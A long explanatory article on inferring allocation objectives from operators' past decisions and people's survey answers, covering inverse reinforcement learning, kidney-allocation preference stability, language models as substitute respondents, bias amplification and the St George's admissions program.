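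The zero weight on floods from 2003 is especially doubtful. It more likely reflects a lack of evidence than an operator who did not mind whether Como flooded. In dry years the lake seldom came close to flooding, so the releases probably contained little information about how much the operator would have given up to prevent it. A controller that used those weights in a wet spring could be dangerous, even though it would fit the recent records well. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) develops an estimator for allocation objectives that change over time, but tests it only in computational experiments.

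The same researchers also studied the case where several decision-makers may want different things. Ten people drove a simulated car on a motorway, for five and a half hours in total. The algorithm alternated between estimating each group's weights and working out which group each driver belonged to. With four groups, one group of three drivers kept to the right and overtook slow vehicles, while another group cared mostly about speed.

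Drivers with similar aims did not always behave alike, and a model trained to copy one driver's actions often failed to predict those of another in the same group. The same could be true of an authority's dispatchers, and pooling their records would make sense only for those who share an objective. The data do not determine how many groups there are, so an analyst has to choose the number.

### When different conditions help

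Objectives are harder to infer from sequences of decisions because an operator may choose an action for its immediate effect or for what it makes possible later. A dam operator who releases water in April may dislike a high lake now or may be expecting storms in May. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of what an expert would do in every state does not determine the reward. Knowing the expert's best policy under two sufficiently different sets of conditions does determine the reward, up to a constant that does not affect decisions.

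*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this idea to several experts who share one reward but work in different environments. A single expert whose environment changes can serve the same purpose. Records from before and after the new equipment arrived at the clinics could therefore show which of the three explanations is right.

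Changing conditions help reveal an operator's aims only if those aims stay the same. At Lake Como, the climate and the floods changed, and the researchers assumed that the operator's aims had changed too. Either change could explain a new pattern of water releases. The more freely an analyst lets the aims vary, the less the changing conditions can reveal about any one set of aims.

Imperfect decisions cause further problems. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs an example in which two experts in different environments are both nearly optimal under the learned reward, yet that reward leads to very poor decisions in a third environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for certain kinds of data, any true reward has an alternative that is indistinguishable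 from it in the original environment but can assign any value at all to actions whose consequences have since changed. These results show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Still, an authority usually wants an explicit objective so that its software can cope with new conditions, which is when these failures occur.

### Learning fairness from an expert's decisions

*Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) uses measures of fairness as features, rather than the physical risks used at Lake Como. Its motivating example is a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness, whose past decisions might reveal principles that others could apply elsewhere.

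In its simplest form, their reward has three parts: accuracy, a penalty for the gap between two groups' approval rates, and a penalty for the same gap among people who are actually qualified. The experiments used 12 features, including the approval rate for each group. Their algorithm, FairIRL, repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the features of the expert's decisions and of every classifier trained so far, beginning with a random one. Each set of features is a point in space.
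2. Find the flat boundary (a line if there are two features) that separates the expert's point from all the others by the widest margin. The direction at right angles to the boundary gives the weights.
3. Train a new classifier that is optimal for those weights, and add its point to the others.

The loop stops when the margin becomes very small or starts to grow. Suppose the only two features are accuracy and equality of approval rates, each scored so that 1 is perfect. The expert scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.95 for equality, and the random classifier scores 0.50 and 0.95. They differ only in accuracy, so accuracy gets all the weight. A classifier trained for accuracy alone then scores 0.85 and 0.80. The expert could evidently have been more accurate by treating the groups less equally, but chose not to. The boundary that best separates the expert from both classifiers now gives accuracy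 a weight of 0.3 and equality a weight of 0.7.

Blandin and Kash's data include how each case turned out, which the expert did not know when deciding. An algorithm with access to the outcomes could train a perfectly accurate classifier and then interpret every mistake by the expert as deliberate. To prevent this, Blandin and Kash required the classifier to treat people with the same visible characteristics identically, whatever their outcomes.

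Blandin and Kash ran 25 trials for each of four experts, using three datasets, two about personal income and one about house prices in Boston. The experts were algorithms that they had trained to satisfy known standards of fairness. On the main income dataset, the experts with the simplest aims could be recognised from their learned weights. For example, the expert designed to equalise approval rates produced a large weight on equal approval rates.

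Behavioural cloning copies decisions directly. It trains a classifier to predict the expert's decisions without inferring the objective behind them. In the clinic example, it would learn to send seven clinics North. Blandin and Kash learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts, used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower, and compared the results with experts trained on Mississippi data. FairIRL generally came closer to those experts than cloning did, especially when the experts put fairness above accuracy, though it did worse on two measures that its features cannot represent.

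They then applied weights from the income data to house prices. Cloning cannot do this, because a rule about people's jobs and education cannot be applied to a housing district. For the two experts whose aims were among the features, FairIRL's classifiers performed much like experts trained on the housing data, and for the other two the results were decent.

Using algorithms as experts let Blandin and Kash check the weights against known aims. It also made the task easier than learning from an admissions board, whose members get tired, disagree and respond to things that no one records. The task was classification with no limit on the number of approvals, so approving one person never meant refusing another. Adding a limit would take only one more constraint in the linear program that trains the classifier. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that their method may learn an expert's bias along with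 their principles, and that several rewards may explain the same decisions.

### What the records leave out

Emergency dispatch in Wales shows how hard it can be to infer an objective from real records. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed a team of two who monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist critical care crews to about 15 of them. The staff skim a list of calls, open some to read the details, and investigate a few further, for instance by listening in, before deciding whether to send a crew.

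When staff are busy, a call must look more serious before they open it, so they skip borderline calls like many of those they open on quiet days. An analyst who ignored workload would think the staff's priorities were inconsistent, even though they may have been applying the same priorities with less time. Wilson and colleagues conclude that nobody can label a decision to open a call as right or wrong without knowing what else needed the staff's attention.

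Much of what the dispatchers in Wales know never reaches a database, so an algorithm would not have it. They remember which crew has faulty equipment, which hospital is short of space today and when a busy crew is likely to be free. In the standard form of an allocation problem, these facts belong to the situation x or to the constraints. If they are missing, a patient who got no crew because none was available looks the same in the data as one the dispatchers considered a low priority. Blandin and Kash had the opposite problem, because they had to stop their algorithm from using facts that the expert lacked.

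Outcomes don't help much either. Records show whether a crew gave critical care, but a patient may die before the crew can act, or may only need a specialist's supervision on the way to hospital. Both would look like wasted trips in the records. Finding patients who should have had a crew but didn't would mean searching hospital notes to find a tiny fraction of calls, which would be slow and expensive.

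Past decisions still have advantages over hypothetical survey answers. The Lake Como records contain more than 23,000 days of decisions, and mistakes could flood a city or ruin a harvest. But a survey lets researchers choose the options and hold everything else fixed, whereas an operator could choose only from what was possible that day. Operators' records also don't directly show what recipients or the public would have chosen.

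The two kinds of data sometimes agree. Björkegren and colleagues asked Mexican residents hypothetical allocation questions in 2023, and the answers broadly matched the values they had inferred from PROGRESA's ranking. But in the lung exercise, the two kinds of data disagreed sharply about distance. With only two cases, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Researchers can also use records to decide what to ask. Dixit and colleagues did this when they took their 11 hypotheses to a planner. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dispatch software could collect regular feedback from staff, for example on a few calls each shift where they disagreed with the software's suggestion. For the clinics, years of records leave three possible explanations, and one question could separate them: how many clinics would the dispatcher send to North if a clinic in South could treat 40 patients a day?

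## Do people's answers reliably show what they value?

Asking the dispatcher how many clinics should go North under new conditions helps only if the answer reliably reflects what the dispatcher wants. The dispatcher might give a different number next week, follow a rule that none of the three formulas can express, or say one thing now and do another when the new equipment arrives. Elicitation assumes instead that people have lasting preferences, that these preferences have roughly the mathematical form the analyst fits, and that the question measures them without changing them.

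Most of the evidence on these assumptions concerns hypothetical kidney patients, because several researchers who worked on the original kidney survey later tested the assumptions.

### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

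Three of the six pairs were easy, and participants gave their usual answer to them at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, participants in the larger study departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. In the smaller study, they did so 10% of the time on the only pair that really divided them. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

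These figures overstate how consistent people are. A participant's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often, so nobody can score below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Two randomly chosen answers from one participant to the same controversial pair would conflict about one time in five.

The repeated answers also show whether a close vote means that people disagree firmly or that everyone is wavering, which the original kidney survey left open. For one pair in the larger study, the answers split 53 to 47, yet participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If they had all been wavering, that figure would have been close to 59%. Most participants therefore had fairly settled views but disagreed with each other.

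Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. A pop-up window in the larger study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer to give their unusual answers to the controversial pairs than their usual ones, with medians of eight and six seconds. Having too much to compare wasn't the whole explanation either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five attributes, like the controversial ones. The changes were most clearly linked to difficulty. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute, scored both patients with those weights, and found that people changed their answers more often when the two scores were close.

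This is awkward for active elicitation. As the method closes in on a resident's favourite number of clinics, its questions get closer to a tie, and the resident is most likely to answer near-ties differently on another day. A wrong answer to a near-tie matters little by the respondent's own standards, because both options are almost equally good, but in kidney allocation it matters a great deal to the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

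### Changed answers and changed minds

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. A person's judgements therefore seem to be only slightly more similar across sessions than the judgements of different people are.

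That comparison exaggerates the problem, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated the exercise with an artificial respondent that always followed the same rules. Its sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, so roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions probably comes from having too few answers. The researchers take the rest as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But it could also be noise, or variation with no consistent direction, since an artificial respondent with fixed rules and occasional lapses would also have scored below 89%.

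*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). A constant level of noise would not produce this pattern, so some people probably did change their minds.

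About half of the participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have grown tired and fallen back on the one or two attributes that mattered most to them, which would make their early answers the better guide to their values. Or the later answers may be better, because people had by then worked out what they cared about. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so an authority would have to decide on other grounds which session's answers to trust.

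Another 153 participants kept using many attributes, changed their answers often and considerably shifted the weight they gave each attribute between sessions. Models trained on these people's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than models of the steadiest group. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person might reverse. Predictions for these participants also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

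### Rules that weights cannot express

Most elicitation methods fit a linear model (a weighted sum). Ten of the 20 Americans interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* used thresholds or other rules that a linear model cannot represent.

One interviewee considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Several ignored differences they considered small. For others, the importance of one attribute depended on another, so that having children counted only if the patient was young, because the children were then probably young too.

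Suppose a respondent thinks that having dependents, however many, is worth as much as four extra years of life from the transplant. A linear model has to give every dependent the same value. If patients have none, one or two dependents, a straight line fitted to the respondent's values (0, 4 and 4) makes each dependent worth two years. The model would then rank a parent of one below a childless patient who would gain three more years, and also below a parent of two who would gain one year less. The respondent would choose the parent of one in both cases. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because a linear formula cannot represent the respondent's rule.

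A designer who knew about the rule could fix this by adding a variable for whether someone has any dependents. The interviews help find such rules, which a list of choices between A and B doesn't reveal directly. More flexible models can fit thresholds that the designer hasn't specified, but they need more answers.

Participants' own accounts still give the linear model some support. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the attributes and adding them together was closest to what they did. They could say which attributes mattered more, but not by exactly how much.

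Some participants had no settled rule to describe. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. One participant chose a patient with a dependent over a patient who would live longer, but added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### When people would rather toss a coin

A paired comparison normally offers no way to express such doubts. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested adding one by showing 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also say that they would flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers.

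Researchers who let participants answer that they are undecided usually discard those answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the choices people made when they had to pick a patient. The table shows the total votes across all 15 pairs. The "majority patient" is the one in each pair who got more votes.

| How the votes were collected and counted | Majority patient | Minority patient |
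|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, coin votes discarded | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, coin votes split equally | 77.3% | 22.7% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred a coin flip chose the majority patient about seven times in ten when they had to pick a patient. They evidently tended to favour that patient, but did not want that preference to decide who got the kidney.

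In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. An algorithm that used the forced choices to break ties would reject the heavier drinker every time.

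People also choose a coin flip for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues had each participant judge 40 pairs of patients and compared several explanations for the coin flips. For 29 of the 106 people who ever chose the coin, the best explanation was that they did so when the patients seemed about equal. For another 22, it was that they did so when both patients had a strong claim. A designer who treats every coin flip as a near-tie would misread those 22 people.

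The same study gives some support to simple formulas. Its indecision models all scored patients with a weighted sum. The best of these models, fitted to only 20 forced choices from each person, predicted the typical participant's other 20 about as well as a neural network did. When each person gives few answers, a slightly wrong formula can be as useful as a model flexible enough to fit the noise.

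### What the question does to the answer

Forcing a choice is one of several ways a question can affect the answer. Another is a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same case because of how the question presents it. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* asked people about dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others, and compared participants who read a text describing the situation with participants who did not. The text made no difference to whether people judged the sacrifice acceptable, but it made them more willing to say they would go through with it. This may not be purely a framing effect, because the text also gave new information by stressing that there was no other way to save the others. Still, the result suggests that asking who should get a kidney and asking whom the respondent would give it to can produce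 different answers.

People's answers also depend on the question format. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites earlier research in which people's choices between two options did not match their answers when they had to fill in a missing number to make the options equal. Health economists use the second format in their QALY questions. A designer could therefore get different weights from the same people by switching formats, and neither set would be obviously wrong.

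The kidney allocations in these surveys are hypothetical. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found that real moral decisions can dramatically contradict hypothetical ones. The gap shrank as they gave people more detail about the hypothetical situation, which is a reason to describe allocations more fully than a table of five attributes does.

Other evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person decides how to share money with another. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment with 1,195 people. Hypothetical answers clustered more tightly around the equal split than answers with a real £1 at stake, and the same happened with £5 and 308 people. In an earlier version of the paper, Espín and Jorrat (2025) report that playing for a real £1 did not make people significantly more selfish. Older results conflict.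 *Imagine being a nice guy* cites one experiment in which a one-dollar stake made people less generous and another in which real money made them slightly more generous.

If the clustering carries over to allocation surveys, they would exaggerate how many people want equal shares, and residents' answers about the clinics would imply too high an α. But people in a dictator game are dividing their own money, so they are tempted to keep it. A member of the public who ranks kidney patients gives up nothing and doesn't face a similar temptation, although a resident of South who is asked how many clinics South should get does.

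*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment to measure the gap between hypothetical and real votes among people with something to gain. A thousand online workers would transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to share out bonuses, for example by the quantity or quality of each person's work. Half would vote hypothetically, and half would know that one of their votes, picked at random, would take effect. The researchers would then try to predict real votes from hypothetical ones. The paper reports no results.

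### What unstable answers are still good for

Instability in individual answers may matter less when an authority needs the view of a population, as it usually does, because an average can be stable even when individuals are not. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* objects that a majority of 53 to 47 is hard to trust when individuals depart from their usual answer 14% of the time. But that majority is doubtful mainly because it is so small. If 1,000 randomly chosen people each answer once, the margin of error is about three percentage points, whether 53% of them firmly support patient A or every one of them picks A 53% of the time.

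Averaging works only when the changes cancel out. If a forced choice pushes everyone towards the lighter drinker, a larger sample will only estimate that bias more precisely. A larger sample won't remove the effect of tiredness either, if tiredness leads most people to fall back on the same attribute. And averaging across people doesn't help a designer who wants to learn from a single operator, such as the clinic dispatcher.

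When only one person is answering, the designer can measure the noise directly by repeating some questions. The kidney studies suggest that the lower error rates in Masti and colleagues' simulation were realistic for difficult pairs. But the simulation reversed answers to easy and difficult pairs alike, while real people's reversals are concentrated in the difficult pairs. The test therefore may not show how well the method would work with real users.

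Accounting for how consistently each person answers does not always make a model more accurate. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) measured each participant's consistency by repeating kidney-allocation questions, then added this measure to a model of the whole group. Accuracy rose in four of six tests and fell in the other two, always by less than one percentage point. Repeating questions also takes time that could be spent asking new ones.

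Another reply is that people sometimes change their answers for the better. While explaining their reasons, four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not count, then noticed while comparing two patients that they might indicate quality of life. On this view, the interviewee was still forming a preference when they gave the earlier answer. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people where their answers conflict and collecting their reasons as well as their choices. That would help distinguish reconsidered answers from lapses of attention, but sessions would be much longer and the interviewer might influence the answers.

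### Language models as substitute respondents

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with those of language models, which are a tempting substitute because they can answer thousands of comparisons without tiring. The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, giving each one the same 14 pairs of patients that people had judged, 60 times over. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in only 0.2 to 6.2% of theirs.

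Asking one model 60 times is arguably more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, and one person is also fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that developers would typically deploy a single model and query it repeatedly, so the spread of its answers is what matters. Either way, an authority could not use the model's answers to estimate how many people disagree with the majority.

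The models' priorities also differed from people's. On the eight profiles from the original kidney survey, the models' top two and bottom two matched people's. In between, many models put light drinking ahead of youth, whereas people did the opposite, and the DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of the other attributes. On several of the pairs that had divided people in the stability studies, most models made the choice that only a minority of people had made. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option.

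Newer models behaved very differently in another study. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning (19 configurations). The models had to choose who should get a kidney, a patient with healthy habits or one whose drinking, smoking or drug use might have contributed to their kidney disease. Among people, 67.6% chose the patient with healthy habits. Most configurations nearly always chose at random and rated it unfair to decide based on past behaviour, even though they largely agreed with people that the other patient was responsible for that behaviour. Reasoning brought most models closer to people's views on responsibility, but if anything made them more likely to choose at random.

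Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario. Their two patients differed only in past behaviour, and the description ruled out any difference in medical outcome. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" did not change the results. However, the models also changed between the studies, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two effects. An authority relying on the models' answers would have concluded from the earlier study that the public hardly ever wants a lottery and from the newer one that it nearly always does, whereas people's own answers fell between those extremes in both studies.

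Developers can bring a model closer to human answers by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting the same people's other choices rose from 58% to 77%. When the data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Fine-tuning also requires the developer to collect thousands of human answers. For the forced choices, a simple decision tree trained on the same answers did slightly better than any of the language models.

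## How does an operator's bias pass into automated allocation?

People can decide consistently and still be unfair. If the dispatcher sends seven of the ten clinics to North partly out of prejudice against South, an algorithm fitted to the records will treat that prejudice as a priority and keep applying it. The records alone don't show whether this has happened, because several legitimate reasons could lead to the same allocation.

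### Five reasons to favour North

Suppose five health authorities each have a dispatcher who regularly sends seven clinics to North, and each dispatcher has a different reason.

| Source of the tilt | The dispatcher's reason | What software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible value | North has no hospital, and people without other care should come first | Keep the priority, if the authority agrees with it |
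| Knowledge missing from the data | Many patients in North are too frail to travel, which the database does not record | Record the fact, and respond when it changes |
| Rule or shortage | South has only enough nurses for three clinics | Treat it as a constraint, and drop it when more nurses arrive |
| Mental shortcut | An outbreak in North two winters ago comes easily to mind, so the dispatcher overestimates illness there | Use the actual illness figures |
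| Prejudice | The dispatcher thinks less of people who live in South | Ignore it |

The decision record is the same in all five authorities. An analyst who assumes that the dispatcher maximises a weighted sum of logarithms will give North a weight of 0.7 in each one. Software using that weight will keep sending seven clinics to North after the nurses arrive or the frail patients move away. The weight describes the dispatcher's aims correctly only in the first authority.

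Bias here means a consistent tilt that the people judging, or those affected, could not justify on reflection. Shortcuts and prejudice fit that definition, but the other three reasons usually don't. Some cases are hard to classify. The Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the 1960s gave a lot of weight to economic status, according to an account that Das quotes. Its members may well have considered this a defensible value. A real dispatcher may also have several of these reasons at once and sincerely mention only the respectable ones.

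### Why more data does not help

Each recorded decision combines the judgement the dispatcher would defend on reflection, a consistent bias, and random error. As with survey answers, averaging many decisions reduces only the random error.

Suppose the dispatcher would, on reflection, send six clinics to North, but habit adds one, and the number also varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of one clinic. The average over k days then has a standard error of 1/√k clinics. After four days the average is likely to be within about one clinic of seven, so an analyst could not rule out six. After 100 days it is likely to be within 0.2 of seven, and the analyst would confidently rule out six even though the dispatcher would choose it on reflection.

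Consulting more people helps only if their biases differ. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models panels whose members' biases have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the judgements of k such people removes as much bias as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

people whose biases are independent. With twelve people trained so similarly that ρ is 0.9, the formula gives 1.1. Their random errors meanwhile fall to 29% of one person's, so the panel looks far more dependable than a single judge while being almost as biased. The formula covers only the part of a bias that varies between people. If every dispatcher in the country shares a tilt, averaging does not reduce it at all.

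The algorithm that fits the weights cannot distinguish bias from preference. It reproduces the operator's decisions as closely as it can, and a consistent prejudice makes this easier, while random errors cannot be reproduced. A model can therefore predict a prejudiced operator's decisions better than those of a fair but erratic one, and an authority that judges models by how well they predict past decisions would prefer the model of the prejudiced operator.

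### From a slight preference to a fixed rule

Software can also amplify an operator's bias. Suppose operators choose between a patient from group A and one from group B who are equal in every way that ought to matter, and they choose A 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which turned choices between kidney patients into scores, gives the two patients scores in the ratio 55 to 45. These scores describe the operators' choices accurately, but an algorithm that maximises the score always chooses the higher-scoring patient when the two are otherwise tied, as it did with the kidney patients. Group B's share of these cases therefore falls from 45% to zero.

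The size of the preference makes no difference in an exact tie, so 51% would have had the same result. Otherwise, the ratio of 55 to 45 means that a patient from group B wins only if the rest of their profile is worth at least 22% more. That is a small handicap compared with the medical factors in the kidney survey, where skin cancer in remission multiplied a patient's score by 0.29. The table shows both factors applied to three pairs of patients who are otherwise alike.

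| The two patients | Operators choose A | Software chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Equally healthy | 55% | 100% |
| Only B has cancer in remission | 81% | 100% |
| Only A has cancer in remission | 26% | 0% |

In the last row, maximising helps group B, because the software never chooses the less healthy patient from group A, whereas the operators did so about a quarter of the time, partly through inconsistency. Whether automation treats group B worse overall therefore depends on how many cases are close. The simulated kidney exchange had enough close cases for the scores to make a large difference to who got a kidney.

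Bias also affects who gets in when a programme has a cutoff. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, a programme accepts the top 10% of candidates from a population whose median chance of success is 5%. A bias roughly doubles the apparent odds of success for one group and halves them for the other. The accepted candidates from the favoured group then have an average true chance of success of 17.7%, compared with 34.1% for those from the disfavoured group. Candidates from the disfavoured group therefore need a much stronger case to get in, and those with merely good cases lose their places. These figures come from a model with assumed parameters, not from a real programme.

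### Many decisions from one set of weights

A biased dispatcher affects one authority, and only during that dispatcher's shifts. A patient passed over on Monday may do better on Tuesday if a colleague with different habits is on duty. If several authorities install software trained on the first dispatcher's records, the same kinds of patients lose out every day in all of those authorities. Arbuzov's catalogue of known patterns includes one like this among employers, in which firms with similar screening errors reject the same applicants.

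Operators also make exceptions. A person who usually favours North can still notice that a particular family in South is in serious trouble. Software can make an exception only if the relevant fact is among its inputs. Authorities often keep a person in charge for this reason, but that person may defer to the software. Das cites a study of predictive policing in which officers treated an algorithm's predictions about suspects as evidence and made more false arrests as a result.

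Past bias can distort the predictions as well as the objective. Allocation software needs to estimate how much each person would benefit, and Das warns that there may be few records of certain kinds of households receiving certain services, sometimes because of earlier bias. Predictions for those households are then less reliable. For example, if caseworkers rarely offered supported housing to young single men, the records would contain little evidence about how well it works for them. Even with a perfectly fair objective, the software would be relying on poor information, and if it kept withholding the service, the records would not improve.

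### Values and errors in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that, without further assumptions, an analyst cannot work out from behaviour alone which part of a tilt in an operator's allocations is an error.

They split a person into two parts. The reward, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habits and mistakes. The person's policy, π, which is what they would do in every situation, is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

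p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R from it. Any reward can fit, because for every reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. So whatever the software does, there is a reward consistent with the observed behaviour under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

An analyst could separate the three earlier explanations for the seven clinics by asking what the dispatcher would do if clinics in South could treat more patients. That question would not distinguish between two dispatchers if one gives North a weight of 0.7 and plans perfectly, while the other weights the districts equally, which calls for five clinics each, but habitually sends two extra clinics to North. Under the logarithmic objective, the treatment rates cancel out, so both dispatchers would send seven clinics to North however many patients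 each clinic could treat. Yet software that served the first dispatcher's values would send seven, and software that served the second's would send five.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

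- The dispatcher wants nothing, and the planner just lists what the dispatcher does.
- The dispatcher's only goal is to do exactly what the dispatcher does, and pursues it perfectly.
- The dispatcher's only goal is to avoid doing those things, and the planner always picks the worst option.

A realistic account is longer, because it also has to specify which mistakes the dispatcher makes and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details, so simplicity favours the absurd pairs. Simplicity is also no help in distinguishing a realistic pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants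 the opposite and plans backwards, since adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program.

The theorem that any reward fits is proven, but the claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with mostly qualitative arguments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. An analyst would in any case reject the explanation that a dispatcher wants nothing. The two dispatchers above are a more practical problem because both are believable.

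Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A few modest assumptions of this kind, plus enough data, might be sufficient. Owain Evans and others had already taken this approach. They specified certain errors in advance, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred people's preferences and errors together.

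In the clinic example, an analyst might assume that the dispatcher makes fewer mistakes when there is time to think. If the dispatcher sent five clinics to North on quiet days and seven on busy ones, the analyst would attribute the extra two to haste. That is reasonable, but it would be wrong if the busy days were busy because more people in North were ill. The analyst would also miss any prejudice that the dispatcher holds on both quiet and busy days.

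The dispatcher's opinion is useful but not decisive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on a well-known puzzle about risky choices, in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. What someone could justify on reflection may therefore depend on which arguments they hear.

### The admissions program at St George's

The best-documented case of inherited bias, and one of the oldest, is an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, began writing it in the 1970s to choose which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed.

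Franglen wanted to save time and make the selection more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. He then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives these details.

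The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the later inquiry, a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. In *A racist episode*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls walking past an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, a difference equal to the sum of the two penalties. The school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman.

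Several people had earlier chances to stop it. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the problem internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which the reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, so they reproduced the bias in past admissions decisions.

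Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988)). Each year, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school. The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

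Lowry and Macpherson considered two excuses people might offer for such a bias. One was that women were more likely to need time off for their families, and the other was that some overseas doctors spoke poor English. In both cases, the penalty would stand in for information missing from the form. The second excuse was wrong, because everyone who applied through that form would have had a good command of English. In response to the first, they thought the answer was to provide childcare, not to refuse to appoint women. They could not have reached either conclusion from the program's scores or the panel's gradings.

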